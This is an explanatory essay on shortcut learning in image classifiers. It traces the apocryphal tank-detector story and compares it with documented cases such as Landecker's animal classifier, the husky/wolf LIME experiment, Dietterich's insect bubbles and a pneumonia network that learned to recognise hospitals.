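*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined how models judge the distance of objects in a picture. Nearer objects usually look larger and sit lower in the frame, so the study used computer-generated scenes where these cues didn't predict distance, and real photographs where they pointed to the wrong answer. The models tended to follow these cues anyway, even though a simple classifier could recover the correct order from their internal representations of the objects. Finding a cue inside a network, such as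 depth or a camera's aperture, therefore doesn't show that the network's answer depends on it.

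## How does the case compare with the story of the tank detector?

Long before Mitchell's book, people were using a similar story about tanks to warn students about neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a typical version in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. In his version, the US Army wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. Its researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of each set. The network then classified the other 100 photographs perfectly. But the Pentagon soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

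The numbers are at least consistent, since a rule based on the weather alone would correctly classify all 200 of the researchers' photographs, and half of the Pentagon's if those had the same mix of weather in both classes.

Yudkowsky argued that success in training doesn't guarantee success once conditions change. He used this point to argue against a proposal to make AI systems love humans by training them to recognise happy faces and voices. He also wrote that he had never found the original source of the tank story, which "might or might not be fact".

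### The search for a source

The writer Gwern Branwen tried to trace the tank story to a real case. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), he collected dozens of retellings and found that they disagreed about almost everything.

In most versions the network responds to the weather, though some say the tanks were photographed in the sun and others say under clouds. In a January 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky instead said that one set of pictures was slightly darker because someone had developed two rolls of film differently. In a 2012 textbook by Blay Whitby, the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network used the angle of the shadows.

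The task and the date vary too. In some versions, the network finds hidden tanks, while in others it separates NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Neil Fraser's *Neural Network Follies* (1998) sets the story in the 1980s and describes a plan to mount cameras on tanks and warn their crews of threats. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set it in the 1991 Gulf War.

Tomaso Poggio, a co-author of the 2007 study that compared HMAX with people on AnimalDB, told a version of the tank story to The New York Times in 2017. In his version, the network distinguished American tanks from Russian ones by the brightness of the picture. By then, Landecker had reported signs of a similar problem in the photographs that Poggio's team had selected.

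The oldest printed version in Branwen's collection comes from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. They called the story a "legend" and set it in the early days of neural networks. In their version, the tanks are in sunshine and shadows are the cue. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in another 1992 book, but left out "the legend of". Neither text gives a source. Later writers who cite a source usually cite Dreyfus or something more recent.

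The best lead came from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had an image-processing company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, he said the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he stood up and said the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy one. He suggested the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

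Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. Branwen guesses that people repeated the suggestion until it became a finding, and that later tellers added the embarrassing failure because the story needed one. This is plausible, though it depends on one man's memory of a remark from half a century earlier.

Branwen also thinks he knows whose talk it was. In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a layered network at Philco-Ford to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The promised funding then went to a group working on an optical technique. Branwen found no mention of a failure in the paper or in Kanal's recollections.

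Kanal and Randall's method also seems to have compared each point in the photograph with its surroundings. Brightening the whole photograph by a fixed amount would not change these comparisons, so the network would have had trouble using overall brightness. It could still have used shadows, since shadows have edges, but Branwen thinks the lighting was similar in all the photographs.

If this was the work Fredkin heard about, his suggestion was probably wrong. But he may have heard a different talk, because the details match only loosely. Fredkin remembered a "random net" and pictures of a field, whereas Kanal and Randall used aerial photographs and estimated their network's weights statistically, without repeated training.

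Either way, the event almost certainly didn't happen as people tell it. No version names the researchers, the laboratory or a report, and the details contradict one another. Kaufman adds that nobody from the project has come forward to correct the story, and that it is suspicious because listeners enjoy feeling cleverer than the experts. Military secrecy might explain some of the silence, as Kanal's classified reports show. Branwen replies that after half a century, declassified reports or follow-up work should have surfaced.

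A less dramatic event of the same kind is quite possible, though. Just before telling the tank story, Minsky described a case he had witnessed. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish sheet music of Bach chorales from sheet music of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the two sets had different notes in one corner of the page. His friend went through the data and agreed that the machine had used this difference to tell the two sets apart.

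The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, includes the tank story as *Incident 29*. The entry describes the story as "potentially apocryphal" and lists the US government as the alleged victim of its own system. It dates the incident to 20 September 2011, the day Thom Blake called the story "probably apocryphal" in an online comment included in Branwen's collection.

### The two cases side by side

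| | Animal classifier | Tank detector (Yudkowsky's version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named researcher | Will Landecker | None |
| Surviving record | Landecker's 2014 dissertation | None |
| Data | AnimalDB, 1,200 photographs, still available | 200 photographs, never traced |
| Accuracy on held-out photographs | About 78% | 100% |
| How the cue came to light | Contribution maps, then a look through the photographs | Poor results in the Pentagon's tests |
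| Failure in use | None reported | No better than chance |

The held-out test could not expose the problem in either case. Branwen points out that some people who tell the tank story wrongly say the network failed on the held-out photographs, which would be a sign of overfitting instead.

The difference in accuracy affects how well we should expect each network to do on new photographs. If the weather predicts the label perfectly, the tank network may have learned nothing about tanks, and without that cue it should do no better than chance. Landecker's network probably used several cues, some of them on the animals themselves, so it would be surprising if its accuracy fell to chance without the blur. Its accuracy was also ordinary for the task, whereas a perfect score on camouflaged tanks should make an experienced researcher suspicious.

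The tank researchers learned of their problem only when the system failed elsewhere, whereas Landecker's maps led him to notice the backgrounds before anything had gone wrong. Fraser concluded from the tank story that a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". Landecker's experiment is a modest counterexample.

But Landecker's reasoning also resembles Fredkin's. Both men noticed a visible difference between two sets of photographs and proposed that the network was using it. Landecker's maps gave him better grounds, but neither man reported testing the proposed cue. People who retold the stories then presented each suggestion as a result, though they changed the tank story far more.

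### The husky and the wolf

Even a detailed published record doesn't prevent this. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether explanations from their method, LIME, help people notice a bad classifier. LIME explains a single answer by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For photographs, it can show which parts of the image counted towards the answer.

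They hand-picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies, with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies, so that the classifier would have a flaw to detect. They trained a simple classifier on features from one of Google's image networks. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They wrote that they had "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

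The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same answers, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

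No group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Still, going from 12 to 25 out of 27 is a big improvement. Since Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the cue themselves, they could check whether the students had found it. Landecker could do this with his L shapes, but not with the animal photographs.

Other people were soon retelling this experiment as an accident. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported on a talk about it. In LWN's account, the researchers discovered the problem by looking into a failed case, and the huskies were mostly indoors. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, also presents the result as a surprise, and moves the snow from the wolves to the huskies. Even the University of California, Irvine, the university of Sameer Singh, one of the researchers, left out the main point in a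 news item about a talk he gave, saying only that a student's wolf and dog classifier had seemed to work at first.

Branwen joked that in another 25 years, students might hear about ecologists who trained a network to count wolves. The husky story has changed in much the same way as the tank story, but anyone can correct the husky story by reading the paper. The same is true of the animal story and Landecker's dissertation.

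### Should people keep telling the tank story?

Fraser conceded in 1998 that the tank story might be apocryphal, "but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well. The story's reasoning holds whether or not the event happened, just as one can teach arithmetic with invented numbers.

The story has also prompted at least one useful experiment. Henderson and Rothe quoted Yudkowsky's version in 2017 when they introduced a tool for examining image classifiers. According to Branwen, they found that covering the sky in a picture of a tank hardly affected a standard network's output, but covering the tank's treads did. This is the right kind of test, although it uses only one picture.

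Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. Listeners can't learn from a myth how common or serious dataset bias is, and developers of tools like LIME need real cases for testing. He also fears that the story makes people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys whose failures are easy to spot and a little funny.

Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Researchers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training photographs, and often start with a network that has already learned from a million varied images. Both practices make it harder for a network to rely on overall brightness. He cites Torralba and Efros (2011), who trained a classifier to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% but was still 36%, so some of what it had learned carried over. Branwen is more worried about systems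 that pursue a badly chosen goal. Better data would not have fixed a boat-racing program, for example, that went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race.

Branwen seems right about the story but a little too relaxed about dataset bias. Losing more than a third of a classifier's accuracy is serious, even if the accuracy stays well above zero. He also asks why, if dataset bias is so common, people repeat a fiction instead of citing real failures. There are some good real examples, including a few on his own list.

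The closest case to the tank story comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a network to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the important pixels showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". He advised randomising the order of the photographs, even without a particular problem in mind.

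Geirhos and colleagues describe a case with higher stakes. A network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the network could predict it fairly well without learning much about the disease.

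The animal case meets part of Branwen's demand. It is real, it has a named researcher and a public set of photographs, and an explanation method revealed the problem. But it is not an ideal test case for such methods, because without a test of the blur nobody knows the right answer. The husky classifier is better for that purpose, though it can't show how often such problems arise by accident. The animal case also shows little about how much harm a shortcut does, and the pneumonia network is a better example there, since Landecker didn't try the animal network on photographs from another source.

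Whether a shortcut does harm also depends on where people use the classifier. Branwen lists the skin-cancer network that responded to rulers as only a possible case of dataset bias, because dermatologists will presumably keep measuring the lesions that worry them. Blur could likewise remain useful to a program that sorts wildlife photographers' work. It would probably help much less with pictures from an automatic trail camera, because nobody adjusts the focus to make the animal stand out.
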